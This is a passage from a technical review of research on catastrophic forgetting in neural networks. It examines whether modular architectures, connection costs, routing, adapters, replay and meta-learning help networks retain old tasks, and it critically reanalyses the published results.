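Ellefsen and colleagues ran 100 simulations with a connection cost and 100 without, each for 20,000 generations with a population of 400. The cost was the number of connections, and it was a factor in selection 75% of the time. In both conditions, selection also favoured animals whose choices differed from those of the rest of the population, because evolution otherwise tended to get stuck.

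The median score was 0.94 with the cost and 0.78 without it. The networks with the cost had a median of 35.5 connections out of a possible 150, compared with 82 for the others.

Ellefsen and colleagues then tested retention directly. They compared only the 50 best runs from each condition, because many runs without a connection cost had produced networks that never learned the items from one or both seasons, and a network can't forget what it never learned. The best network from each run spent 50 days learning the winter items and then 20 days learning the summer items. Networks with a connection cost kept more of their winter performance and also learned the summer items better.

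In another test, Ellefsen and colleagues ran each network through 80 new lifetimes. At the end of every season, they switched off learning and checked whether the network responded correctly to the full set of summer items and the full set of winter items. Networks with a connection cost more often got both sets entirely right, and they retained more sets from one season to the next. The number of sets forgotten did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but the networks with a connection cost had learned more sets, so they forgot a smaller percentage.

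The advantage persisted when Ellefsen and colleagues changed the number of years, seasons or food items. It shrank but remained significant when they made the seasons two or four times as long.

### How much of the advantage is memory?

As a control, Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks that could not retain anything. At every change of season, the simulation reset all the weights that neuromodulated learning could change to random values. The median scores were:

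| | Weights carry over | Weights reset each season |
|---|---|---|
| With a connection cost | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Without a connection cost | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The connection cost gave no significant advantage when the weights were reset, and Ellefsen and colleagues conclude that it specifically helps networks resist forgetting. But the reset lowered the score by only 0.03 in networks with a connection cost and raised it by 0.13 in networks without one. Most of the original gap of 0.16 therefore comes from how badly the networks without a cost did when they kept their old weights.

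The scoring rule also limits how much memory can raise an animal's score. An animal that eats every unfamiliar item and learns from a single taste would, in a season of 20 decisions, eat all ten nutritious servings and each of the two poisonous items once. It would score 0.5 + (10 − 2)/20 = 0.90, even if it forgot everything between seasons. With perfect memory, it would make these mistakes only in its first summer and first winter, so over a lifetime of 120 decisions it would score 0.5 + (60 − 4)/120 = 0.97. For this strategy, perfect memory adds only about 0.07.

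The networks without a connection cost scored 0.78, well below what an animal with no memory between seasons can achieve. Forgetting alone can't explain this, so the networks must also have had trouble learning, or relearning after a switch. Their better score after a random reset suggests that the weights from one season made the next harder to learn. Lee and colleagues saw something similar in student networks that got stuck on a second task they could have learned from random weights.

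The reset may have had another effect. The networks in this control evolved separately under the new conditions, so selection could favor fast learning without having to balance it against memory.

The daily scores also suggest a difference in learning. Networks with a connection cost scored higher on every day of their lives, including the first summer, when they had no earlier season to forget. The retention tests do show some benefit for memory, but the difference between 0.94 and 0.78 greatly overstates it.

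### What did the modules separate?

Ellefsen and colleagues proposed two ways modules could help. A network might keep what it knows about summer and winter in separate modules, which would protect its knowledge of one season while the animal learned about the other. It might also separate the circuit that handles reward and punishment from the circuit that decides what to eat, which could make learning more precise even if there were only one season.

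They counted only how often a network's most modular division put the reward and punishment inputs in a different group from the food inputs. This happened in 31% of the runs with a connection cost and 4% of those without. They did not report how many networks separated summer from winter. Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, later wrote that the 2015 networks had no functional modules for the different seasons, so the main theory remained untested. Clune was an author of both papers.

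The 35 networks with a separate reward module had a median score of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the rest. But 31 of the 35 came from runs with a connection cost, so other effects of the cost could explain the difference. The 0.87 is also lower than the 0.94 for all runs with a cost. Either the two scores come from different tests, or the networks with a reward module did worse than others that evolved under the same conditions.

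Sparsity could explain the better retention just as well as modularity. With fewer connections, summer and winter signals are less likely to meet in the same hidden units, whether or not the network is modular. Across the 200 best networks, performance correlated with both sparsity and modularity, but more strongly with sparsity. Ellefsen and colleagues favour an explanation in which sparsity leads to modules and modules reduce forgetting, but they acknowledge that sparsity itself may have reduced it. The experiment did not compare equally sparse networks that differed in modularity.

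The difference in Q was small. Among networks without a separate reward module, the median Q was 0.25 with a connection cost and 0.20 without one. Some of this difference may come from sparsity alone.

Higher modularity also helped little without neuromodulation. When Ellefsen and colleagues removed the modulatory units, median Q was 0.33 with a connection cost and 0.26 without one, both higher than the values above. But the networks scored only 0.72 and 0.70, respectively, and learned too little for a meaningful test of forgetting.

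The task itself partly separated the seasons, because summer and winter items had separate inputs. As in the networks of Holton and colleagues, the connections from inactive inputs did not change, whether or not the network was modular. Interference could arise only deeper in the network, where signals from both seasons used the same connections. Ellefsen and colleagues suggest testing whether the technique still helps when tasks share inputs.

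The experiment offers little support for the claim that the threat of forgetting produces modules. Selection favoured retention both with and without a connection cost, since an animal that remembered its summer foods had an advantage when summer returned, yet the networks that evolved without the cost were less modular. The pressure to retain might still have made them somewhat more modular than networks that had nothing to retain. The runs with forced forgetting could provide that comparison, but Ellefsen and colleagues report only performance for those runs.

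Simulations of gene networks give this claim more support. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) describes networks that become modular when they must produce new patterns of gene activity while preserving old ones. A single network must produce all the patterns under different conditions, and modules keep the patterns from interfering with one another. However, selection applies the old and new targets together, which is more like interleaved training than sequential training. The 2015 gene-network model that failed to produce modules alternated its targets, though it also differed in other ways.

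### Separating the seasons with diffusing signals

Velez and Clune tried to produce the seasonal modules that were missing in 2015. They kept the three-year life with two seasons, but summer and winter now shared the same three inputs, which described each food item as a pattern of three bits. In each season, one randomly chosen bit determined whether an item was nutritious. Each season had its own feedback input and its own output, and wider hidden layers left more room for separate paths.

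The experimenters also introduced a learning signal that spreads through space, as some chemicals do in the brain. Every unit has a position, and they placed one signal source at the far left of the network and another at the far right. The left source responds to feedback in summer and the right one to feedback in winter. Each source affects only units within a fixed range, and its effect weakens with distance. Feedback from the two seasons therefore changes connections on opposite sides of the network.

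Velez and Clune compared these networks with networks that used ordinary neuromodulation, in which modulatory units send signals through connections. They evolved both types with and without a connection cost, in 50 runs each. They tested the best network from each run in 80 lifetimes and counted the seasons that ended with the network able to follow both the summer and winter rules. Except by luck, a network can't follow both before the end of its second season, so at most five seasons per lifetime count and the maximum is 5 × 80 = 400.

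Networks with diffusing signals reached a median of 395 without a connection cost and 381 with one. Networks with ordinary neuromodulation reached 84 in both cases, and Velez and Clune attribute all 84 to chance. In 14 of the 80 lifetimes, summer and winter had the same rule, so a network that knew one also knew the other in all six seasons. When Velez and Clune switched off learning at the end of life, networks with diffusing signals had a median score of 1. Networks with ordinary neuromodulation scored 0.75, the score for knowing one season perfectly and guessing in the other.

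To find out which connections the networks used in each season, Velez and Clune removed connections that had little effect on the output. The best networks usually had separate summer and winter paths. In a lesion test, removing a single connection from either path reduced performance only in that path's season. This is a double dissociation, which the 2015 experiment did not provide.

Networks with more separate summer and winter paths also retained more, including a few with ordinary neuromodulation. Velez and Clune interpret this as evidence that functional modules reduce forgetting. But they identified the paths only after the animal's life ended. A network that has forgotten the summer rule no longer has a working summer path, so forgetting may have lowered the measured modularity.

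The recorded weight changes explain the good retention more clearly. With diffusing signals, learning in each season changed the connections that would form that season's path and left the other season's path unchanged. With ordinary neuromodulation, learning in one season also changed connections needed in the other. This difference fits the mathematical argument for separation.

The experimenters supplied most of this separation themselves. They gave each season its own output and its own source of diffusing signals, and placed the sources at opposite ends of the network. When evolution placed the sources in preliminary experiments, they often ended up too close together or received unrelated inputs, and learning was no longer specific to one season. The result therefore supports the claim that separate parts protect old skills, but not the claim that the threat of forgetting creates that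 separation.

The connection cost made no difference to retention in this experiment. Velez and Clune suggest that their task was easier than the 2015 one, so networks performed well enough without the cost. That may explain the overall scores, but networks with ordinary neuromodulation were correct on both seasons no more often than expected by chance, so their retention had plenty of room to improve. The new experiment also used different inputs and outputs and a much lower learning rate, so its result does not directly contradict the earlier one, but it does show that a connection cost does not always prevent forgetting.

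### Changing goals in an image classifier

Chen and Murata (2020), in *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, applied Kashtan and Alon's changing goals to a network that learns by backpropagation instead of evolution. They trained a convolutional network, a type of image classifier that applies small filters across a picture, on 50,000 photographs from ten categories. After every pass through the photographs, the goal switched between recognizing airplanes and recognizing trucks. They also repeatedly shrank the filter weights by 1%, which acts as a kind of connection cost.

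This network had a modularity score of 0.204, compared with 0.187 for one that learned only airplanes without shrinkage. Shrinkage with a single goal raised the score to 0.200, about three quarters of the full increase. A network that learned trucks for 100 passes and then airplanes for 600, without shrinkage, scored 0.193. These are small differences between individual networks. In further tests, modularity tended to rise as Chen and Murata increased the number of alternating goals from two to eight.

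Despite the paper's title, Chen and Murata's main test measured how quickly the trained networks learned a new category, such as cats or ships, rather than how much they forgot. The network with alternating goals learned both categories faster than the one trained only on airplanes, which is evidence of transfer. The test did not measure whether a network that had learned to recognize cats could still recognize trucks. The goals also alternated so frequently that the training was closer to interleaved than sequential.

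Chen and Murata then tried to create modules directly. They trained a network on a single goal, used an algorithm to find groups in its wiring and regularly shrank only the connections between groups. The best version reached a modularity score of 0.55, compared with 0.23 for ordinary training, and learned new categories faster. Shrinking a similar number of randomly chosen connections gave no benefit, so the location of the weak connections seemed to matter. But the control was imperfect. It chose new connections on every pass, so a connection that shrank on one pass could recover on the next.

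## Do networks designed with separate parts forget less?

Engineers can build separate parts into a network instead of relying on evolution or training to produce them. The simplest design trains a new network for each task and never changes it again. This eliminates forgetting, but it also prevents transfer between tasks, and someone has to label each input with the network to use. More complex designs are meant to restore transfer, and a few are meant to work without labels. All these designs are relevant only to the claim that modules protect old skills.

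### Columns, masks and reusable modules

A progressive network starts with one column of layers for task A. When training on A is finished, the engineer freezes that column and adds another for task B, whose layers also receive activity from A's layers. Training on B can therefore use A's features but can't change them, so in the curvature formula d is zero for every weight that A uses. The disadvantage is that the network grows with every task. Each column receives activity from all the earlier ones, so ten tasks need ten columns and 45 sets of connections between columns. Each column also has its own output, so the user has to know which task an input belongs to in order to choose the right output.

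Hard attention to the task (HAT) keeps the network at a fixed size and learns a mask for each task that turns some units up and others down. The masks also block gradient updates to connections that are important to earlier tasks. Later tasks can use these connections but can't retrain them, so less and less of the network remains free to train. HAT also needs a task label to select the right mask.

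Routing divides each layer into modules and picks a combination of them for each task or each input, so tasks that need the same feature can share a module. One method, MNTDP, searches for a good path through the modules when a task arrives and stores that path under the task's label. Another trains a small network, called a router, to set how much each module contributes. If each task has its own router, this method also needs task labels.

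*Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) introduced local module composition (LMC), a routing method that needs no label at test time. Each module has two parts. One processes the input, usually with a layer of image filters. The other measures how familiar the input is, in most layers by reconstructing it from the module's output. The reconstruction error is low only when the input resembles the module's training data. The layer adds up the outputs of all its modules, weighting each in proportion to e^(−error). If two modules have errors of 0.5 and 2.5, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

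When a batch of training images is unusual for every module in a layer, LMC adds a new module there. It first trains the new module to produce outputs similar to the inputs that modules in the layers above were trained on, so those modules are easier to reuse. LMC freezes existing modules whenever the task changes, so it still requires a signal during training when a new task begins.

Ostapenko and colleagues compared these methods on five streams of image-classification tasks. In four streams, the last task is a variant of the first, with less data, more data, slightly different images or shuffled labels. In the fifth, the tasks are unrelated. The table below averages the published results over the five streams. The last column is the accuracy on a task at the end of the stream minus the accuracy just after training on it, averaged over tasks.

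| Method | Needs task label at test | Final accuracy (%) | Change on old tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, wide network | yes | 45.2 | −20.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | yes | 57.8 | −4.6 |
| Masks (HAT) | yes | 59.7 | −1.0 |
| Replay | yes | 61.7 | −0.2 |
| One network per task | yes | 63.2 | 0 |
| Stored paths (MNTDP) | yes | 65.3 | 0 |
| One router per task | yes | 63.3 | 0 |
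| MNTDP, most confident path | no | 38.2 | −10.2 |
| One shared router | no | 24.8 | −37.8 |
| Replay, single output layer | no | 58.1 | −1.5 |
| LMC | no | 63.3 | −1.3 |

When task labels are given, networks that store a path for each task forget nothing and are also more accurate than separate networks. The extra accuracy comes from transfer between related tasks. MNTDP, one such network, scored 67.9% on a sequence of tasks that ended with slightly different images, while separate networks scored 63.1%. On unrelated tasks, the scores were 64.0% and 63.9%.

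A method can prevent forgetting and still perform poorly. In the stream with slightly different images, HAT forgot nothing but reached only 50.1%, so it must have learned some tasks poorly. HAT was also trained with a different optimizer from the other methods, which may have contributed to its low score.

Without task labels, a modular network can fail on old tasks even if its old modules haven't changed, a weakness that the mathematics of gradient steps doesn't reveal. When MNTDP had to choose the path with the most confident output, its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 38.2%. A single router shared by all tasks did even worse, and lost more on old tasks than a network with no protection against forgetting. Both methods freeze their old modules, so the knowledge is still in the weights, but the network no longer selects the modules that hold it. A router can also forget because it is itself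 a network that learns tasks in sequence.

LMC mostly avoids this problem because each module's measure of familiarity is frozen along with the module. LMC fails when the input doesn't reveal the task. In the stream with shuffled labels, it recognized the images of the last task as those of the first and gave them the old labels. Its accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 66.7% for a version that used the task label to choose the output layer. Ibrahim's reversed task had the same problem.

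Choosing modules also gets harder as their number grows. On a sequence of 100 tasks, MNTDP with labels reached 68.9% with 142 modules. LMC reached 63.9% with 32 modules, even with a label to choose the output layer, and only about 61% in a run that ended with 98. On 30 of these tasks the gap was smaller, 64.6% against 62.4%. (The paper's text states gaps of 6.58 and 1.86 points, which do not match its own accuracies.)

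Choosing modules by input helps when a familiar task appears in a new form. Ostapenko and colleagues trained networks on five pairs of handwritten digits, each in only one combination of foreground and background colours, then tested every pair in every combination. LMC did much better on the unseen combinations than MNTDP or EWC. MNTDP had to use the path stored for each pair of digits, including modules trained on the wrong colours. When the colours of the zeros and ones were swapped, its accuracy was 24% lower than LMC's.

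A task can also need different modules at different moments. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (Shan, Minni and Duncker, 2025) studies six tasks built from shared stages. In one, the network sees a stimulus, remembers its direction and then responds towards it. Another is the same except that the network responds in the opposite direction. A statistical model infers the current stage, which determines how a recurrent network combines small sets of weights. Shan and colleagues report less forgetting than with EWC or with a method that pushes tasks into perpendicular subspaces. But this system also needs a task label, because the inputs at the end of the two memory tasks are identical.

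### One network or two modules

The methods in the table differ in many ways besides modularity. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) makes a simpler comparison between one recurrent network and two modules. It uses the plant task of Holton and colleagues, in which networks learn task A, then task B, and are then retested on A. B's rule was again the same as A's, slightly different (Near) or very different (Far).

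The single network had 50 recurrent units. The modular network had two modules of 25 units each, with no connections between them, and a shared output layer. One module received only plants from task A, and the other only plants from task B. The two networks had the same number of units, but the single network had 3,100 recurrent and input weights, while the modular network had 1,850.

Korte and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 2, where small values put a network in the rich regime and large values put it in the lazy regime. They trained each design at each scale on 305 schedules from the human experiment, for a total of about 3,050 networks. In each phase, each network went through its schedule's 120 trials 100 times.

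The modular and single networks both learned both tasks almost perfectly. In the lazy regime, they retained task A about equally well. In the rich regime, the modular network retained task A, while the single network forgot more, especially when the tasks differed. The single network's retest accuracy fell furthest in the Far condition at the smallest initial scales. When task B had the same rule as task A, the two designs did about equally well.

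This is partly because lazy networks forget little even without modules. In Holton and colleagues' experiments, too, lazy networks mostly kept to rule A at the retest. Korte and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They counted how many perpendicular directions captured 99% of the variance in each network's hidden activity, and found that this number dropped sharply in the rich regime. They propose that tasks compete when fewer directions are available, so separate modules begin to matter. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because, as they acknowledge, the initial scale also affects how training proceeds.

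The large drop in the Far condition partly reflects the scoring. Accuracy is 1 minus the error as a fraction of 180°, so with the angles used by Holton and colleagues, a network that switches completely to rule B still scores 0.83 in the Near condition but 0 in the Far condition. Korte and colleagues therefore also estimated how often networks used rule B at the retest. For the single network, this estimate was high in both conditions. An earlier version of the study, *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), describes it as highest in the Near condition.

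Some forgetting in the Far condition is still unexpected, since Holton and colleagues' networks went back to rule A in that condition. But those networks shared only the readout between tasks. Korte's single network also shares its recurrent weights, so training on B can disturb A by changing those weights too.

The modular network's good retention follows almost entirely from its design. When a plant from task B appears, A's module receives an input of zero. Its units have no constant term, so if their activity starts each trial at zero, it stays there. The gradient for an output weight is proportional to the activity of the unit it comes from, so the output weights for A's module don't change. Training also used no momentum or weight decay, which could have changed them. The only values that both tasks can change are the four constant terms of the output layer. Under the network's equations,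 the modules are therefore very nearly independent, although Korte and colleagues say that the shared output layer keeps them from working as two independent systems.

This independence also limits transfer. When task B begins, its module is still untrained, so it has learned nothing from task A's rule. The modular network's transfer was low and changed little with the similarity of the tasks.

The reported geometry is harder to understand. Korte and colleagues found that in rich modular networks, the task subspaces were closely aligned when the rules were the same, further apart in the Near condition and furthest apart in the Far condition. But if each task activates only its own module, the subspaces should be perpendicular in every condition. The paper also describes the measurement as the largest angle between subspaces in the main text but as the smallest in the appendix. The retention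 result doesn't depend on this measurement.

The modular networks kept their advantage with modules of 6 to 50 units, with up to three recurrent layers, and with up to half of the possible connections between modules in place. When both modules received all the inputs, the improvement was weaker and the task subspaces overlapped more. Routing inputs by task was therefore an important part of the protection, and separate recurrent wiring gave less protection without it.

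### When modules don't specialize

Separate wiring may achieve so little when the inputs are shared because modular wiring alone does not ensure functional specialization. In Béna and Goodman's networks, which had two halves of 25 units each, specialization was still weak at Q above 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. For these networks, Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), where p is the fraction of possible connections between the halves that are present. A Q of 0.4 therefore corresponds to p = 1/9, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction.

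Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs, the outputs and the size of the halves to see what made the halves specialize. They specialized much more when each received only its own digit than when both received both digits. With shared inputs, they specialized mainly when they were so small that neither could recognize both digits on its own. They specialized less when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then revealed much about the other. A shared output layer increased specialization, as did a narrow layer of five units before the output.

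Specialization also changed from moment to moment. It dropped as soon as the halves began to exchange information over many connections. When only one digit was visible, the half that normally processed the other digit began to represent the visible one. In sequential training, inputs from a new task could similarly activate units in a module for an old task, allowing gradient steps to alter their weights. This is only an inference, because Béna and Goodman trained each network on a single task and did not measure forgetting.

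Networks that develop modular wiring during training may forget less for other reasons. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) required each unit's outgoing connections to be either all excitatory or all inhibitory, as they typically are in brains, though a unit could switch type during training. They trained the network on four tasks in turn, over ten rounds. Two "Go" tasks required choosing the stronger of two signals, and two "Anti" tasks required choosing the weaker. The network forgot less than an ordinary recurrent network, and its gradients for the Go and Anti tasks were nearly perpendicular, which by the slope formula means little interference.

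Networks of this type also had more modular wiring, but Wang and colleagues measured modularity after training on a mixture of 20 different tasks. The wiring was also sparser, which could account for some of the improvement, as in the evolution experiments of Ellefsen and colleagues. The restriction on signs also made training more stable, so modularity is only one of several possible reasons for the better retention.

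### Replay and weight protection

Replay and weight protection reduce forgetting without dividing the network in advance. Replay needs stored examples from old tasks, which put information about those tasks back into the gradient. Weight-protection methods such as EWC need only estimates of how important each weight is.

In the table above, replay lost only 0.2 points on old tasks, close to the perfect retention of stored paths, though its final accuracy was 3.6 points lower. Its average loss is so small partly because one stream repeats the first task at the end with more data, which improved accuracy on old tasks. Ostapenko and colleagues gave replay a large store of old examples, equal in memory to the largest network LMC could build. EWC retained less than replay but far more than plain fine-tuning. Extra capacity alone helped little, as widening the network reduced the loss under plain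 fine-tuning only from 22.6 to 20.9 points.

These methods can still produce separation inside the network. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021) examined how activity in the hidden layers of image classifiers changes during sequential training. In one experiment, they divided ten categories of photographs into two tasks of five. In another, both tasks used the same broad categories but different kinds of object within each, so only the images changed between tasks.

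Most of the forgetting came from the layers nearest the output. Ramasesh and colleagues could freeze the lowest layers after task 1 with little effect on task 2 accuracy, so both tasks could use the same low-level features. In the first version of the paper, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) also reset some layers to their earlier weights after training on both tasks. Resetting the highest layers recovered much more of the lost task 1 accuracy than resetting the lowest. In classifiers like these, modules would be most useful near the output, while separating the lower layers would mainly reduce transfer between tasks.

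Ramasesh and colleagues compared task subspaces by taking the k directions in which activity varied most during each task and averaging the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets. The result is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If two planes share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, it is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Ordinary training on task 2 largely erased task 1's subspace in the highest layers. Afterward, the activity for task 1's images in those layers lay closer to task 2's subspace than to task 1's original one.

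Both replay and the weight penalties kept the activity in the highest layers more stable, but in different ways. With even a small amount of replay, the two tasks occupied more nearly perpendicular subspaces. With EWC and a similar penalty called synaptic intelligence, the subspaces still overlapped and the tasks reused each other's features.

This difference makes sense given how the methods work. A penalty keeps important weights near their old values, so the network has to learn the new task using many of the existing features. Replay measures errors on both tasks, and the network can reduce both errors by representing the tasks in separate directions. But perpendicular subspaces can share units, so the result does not show that replay creates separate groups of units. The result does show that good retention doesn't require separate subspaces, since the penalties reduced forgetting while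 the tasks still shared features.

How a network represents two tasks also depends on what it learned earlier. In the 2020 version, a network that first learned to tell two kinds of object apart forgot less when the next task also involved objects than when it involved animals. But a network that first learned two animals and two objects together forgot more about the objects than about the animals when trained on new objects. Ramasesh and colleagues argue that the first network had no reason to represent animals and objects differently, so even an animal task overlapped substantially with what it had learned, whereas the second network had already learned to separate them.

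Their mathematical model of this effect freezes the features after task 1 and trains only the final layer, as in the three-unit example. It predicts little forgetting when the tasks' features barely overlap and the most forgetting at intermediate similarity, as in the experiments of Lee and colleagues.

Ramasesh and colleagues added a category called "other", filled with random images, to a task with two categories. The extra category encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently from those in the original two categories, and this could reduce forgetting when the network later learned a new task. This suggests that changing the training data can reduce forgetting without changing the architecture.

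### Experts and adapters in language models

Language models have many more weights than the networks above and are usually pretrained extensively before they are trained on a new task. Pretraining can itself reduce forgetting. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that large pretrained networks were much more resistant to forgetting than networks trained from random weights. They tested image classifiers and transformers, the type of network used for language models.

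A mixture-of-experts model is the most common kind of language model with built-in parts. Some of its layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. If an expert receives no tokens from the new data, the loss on those tokens gives it no gradient. Training on a new subject whose tokens went to only a few experts would therefore leave the others mostly unchanged.

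But mixtures of experts usually don't assign experts to tasks. The router and the experts learn together, and the same expert can process tokens from many subjects. Many models also add a term to the loss that spreads tokens more evenly across the experts, so new data will probably reach most of them. Every token also passes through shared layers that combine information from different tokens, and continued training can change those layers too.

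The router is another shared part. If training on new data changes it, the router may send familiar tokens to experts that never learned to process them. An experiment by Ostapenko and colleagues with a shared router shows how severe the resulting forgetting can be in a small image classifier. A language model's router works differently, choosing among experts for every token, so the loss there could be larger or smaller. But the experiment shows that freezing the experts would not guarantee retention.

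Another approach is to train the experts separately and combine them afterwards. FlexOlmo, a 2025 language model from the Allen Institute for AI, does this so that organizations can contribute experts without sharing their data. Training one expert doesn't change the others' weights, so it can't overwrite what they have learned. The difficulty is getting separately trained experts to work together and choosing the right one for each input.

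Ostapenko and colleagues tested a small version of this idea with LMC. They trained two modular networks on different sets of images, including digits that appeared mostly on a red background for one network and mostly on green for the other. They then pooled the modules, layer by layer, without further training. The combined network used modules from the first network for red backgrounds and from the second for green ones, and the two sets of modules helped each other on the digits. This worked because each module had its own measure of how familiar an input was. A single router would have needed training on both networks' data.

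Low-rank adapters add a small trainable part to a frozen model. If W is a frozen table of weights and x is the activity entering it, the layer computes

Wx + BAx

where A and B are two much smaller tables that training can change. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many.

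Because W never changes, switching off the adapter restores the original model exactly. With the adapter on, the model can still do worse on old tasks. The output for an old input x stays the same only if BAx is zero, for example because x is perpendicular to all 16 rows of A, and ordinary training on a new task does not ensure this. An adapter therefore guarantees retention only if something switches it off when the old task returns, which again requires a task label or a reliable router. If the engineer merges the adapter into W to make the model simpler to run, the original model can be restored only if a copy of the adapter or the original weights was kept.

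A fair test has to compare these designs with a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, after the same pretraining and with the same compute for the new task. With equal compute per token, a mixture of experts still has more total weights than a dense model. Low-rank adapters may also forget less simply because they learn less, so the test should compare retention between models that perform equally well on the new task.

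## How could forgetting push a network toward modules?

While a network trains on task B, the loss measures only its errors on B. Suppose two possible changes to the weights would reduce those errors equally, but one would ruin performance on task A and the other would preserve it. Gradient descent does not favor the harmless change, because it uses only the loss on B. If A comes back later, its loss will be high and training will repair the damage. But the gradient at that point indicates only how to reduce the current loss on A, not how an earlier step on B could have avoided the damage.

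In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 100 hidden units on small images of a blurred spot. One task depended on the spot's horizontal position and the other on its vertical position, and two extra input units signalled which task applied. When the tasks were interleaved, the network learned both perfectly, and about 20% of its hidden units came to serve only one task. When it trained on the tasks sequentially, it forgot the first and developed no such units. The task signal stayed constant while the network trained on each task, so the network could learn each one without using the signal, and it ended up applying the second rule to both tasks.

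The schedule that caused catastrophic forgetting therefore produced less functional specialization than the one that didn't. Forgetting can push a network toward modules only if something penalizes forgetting. This could be a second learning process that scores retention, or a learning rule that does more than reduce the current error.

### Scoring what the network retains

In meta-learning, an inner loop trains a network as usual, and an outer loop measures the result and adjusts what the inner loop starts from, such as the initial weights, the hidden features or the gates. If the outer loop measures performance on old tasks, forgetting lowers the score. Evolution served as the outer loop for the networks of Ellefsen and colleagues, since it selected animals by their scores over a whole lifetime.

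The slope formula shows what such an outer loop would favour. After one step on B, the loss on A is approximately

L_A − η (g_A · g_B)

where L_A is the loss before the step and g_A · g_B is the dot product of the two gradients. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, propose training networks to make this dot product large. This encourages a network to share weights where the gradients agree and to separate them where they conflict.

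In the earlier three-unit network, tasks A and B share the second unit and have targets 1 and −1. With all weights at zero, the gradients of their losses are (−1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so their dot product is −1. A gradient step of size 0.1 on B raises A's loss from 0.5 to about 0.6. A gate that silenced the shared unit during B would keep A's loss at 0.5, so the outer loop would favour the gate. But if B's target were 1, the dot product would be +1, and the same step would lower A's loss to about 0.4. The gate would block this improvement, so the outer loop would favour sharing.

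An outer loop often can't know whether future tasks will agree with old ones. Let e_A and e_B be the errors on the two tasks (output minus target), and let s be the dot product of their hidden activities. If only the output weights learn, the exact loss on A after a step on B is

½(e_A − ηe_B s)² = ½e_A² − ηe_A e_B s + ½η²e_B² s²

If the error on B is equally likely to be positive or negative, the middle term averages to zero. The last term is harmful unless s is zero. When the answers to new tasks are arbitrary, protecting A therefore favours perpendicular activity.

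Perpendicular activity patterns can share active units, as (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) do, but only if some activities are negative. In many networks, a hidden unit's activity can't fall below zero. Two hidden patterns in these networks are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, so pressure for perpendicular activity is also pressure to use separate units.

Interleaved training already pushes the weights slightly in the direction that increases g_A · g_B. When a network takes a step on A and then one on B, the first step slightly changes the second gradient, and averaging this change over both orders gives the push. Riemer and colleagues' method builds on Nichol and Schulman's analysis of this effect. It repeatedly takes a series of steps on single examples, some new and some stored, with the option of keeping only part of the resulting change in the weights. The effect requires examples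 from both tasks, so it can't protect A during a long block of B unless the network also trains on stored examples of A.

### What emerged from meta-learning

Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, built an outer loop that penalizes interference. Their method, OML, divides a network into layers that produce features and layers that turn those features into answers. The inner loop trains only the answer layers, one example at a time. The outer loop then measures the loss across the whole problem and adjusts both sets of layers.

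They tested OML on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The outer loop used 963 characters. They then froze the features and trained the network on unseen characters, one after another, with 15 images of each. The table shows accuracy on new images after the network had learned 50 characters.

| Preparation | Characters in sequence (%) | Images shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|
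| Ordinary pretraining, all layers keep learning | 4.6 | 54.0 |
| Ordinary pretraining, features frozen | 21.2 | 54.3 |
| OML, features frozen | 64.7 | 75.1 |

OML scored about 10 points lower when it trained on the images in sequence instead of shuffled. The drop was 33 points for frozen pretrained features and 49 for a network that kept training all its layers. OML also did better than these alternatives with shuffled images, so part of its advantage comes from faster learning. A second outer loop serves as a control because it rewarded fast learning from a whole batch but did not measure the interference that builds up over a stream of examples. In tests with up to 200 characters, its features worked as well as OML's with shuffled images but worse in sequence, so scoring the effects of sequential learning did improve retention.

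OML's features were also much sparser. A typical image activated 3.8% of the feature units, compared with 38% after ordinary pretraining, although OML's objective had no sparsity term. Every unit responded to at least some images. When Javed and White trained another network directly for similar sparsity, 14% of its units never responded to any image. The most accurate version of that network activated 15% of its units per image, and it still forgot more than OML. Their sparsity table omits the control that rewarded only fast learning, so it doesn't establish that the pressure against forgetting caused the sparsity.

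In *Learning to Continually Learn* (2020), Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues added gates to this approach. In their system, ANML, one network classifies an image while another takes the same image as input and multiplies each of the first network's features by a number between 0 and 1. The gating network receives no label for the task the image belongs to. In the inner loop, the classifier takes 20 training steps on a single character. The outer loop then measures the classifier's loss on that character and on 64 images drawn from all the training characters, and uses the result to adjust the gating network and the classifier's initial weights.

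After this preparation, ANML learned 600 new characters in sequence, over 9,000 steps. It classified 63.8% of new images correctly, compared with 18.2% for OML and 44.2% for a version of OML that trained only its last layer. With the images shuffled, ANML reached 71%, so learning in sequence lowered its accuracy by about a tenth. The relative drop was 70% for OML, 27% for its last-layer version and 99% for ordinary pretraining.

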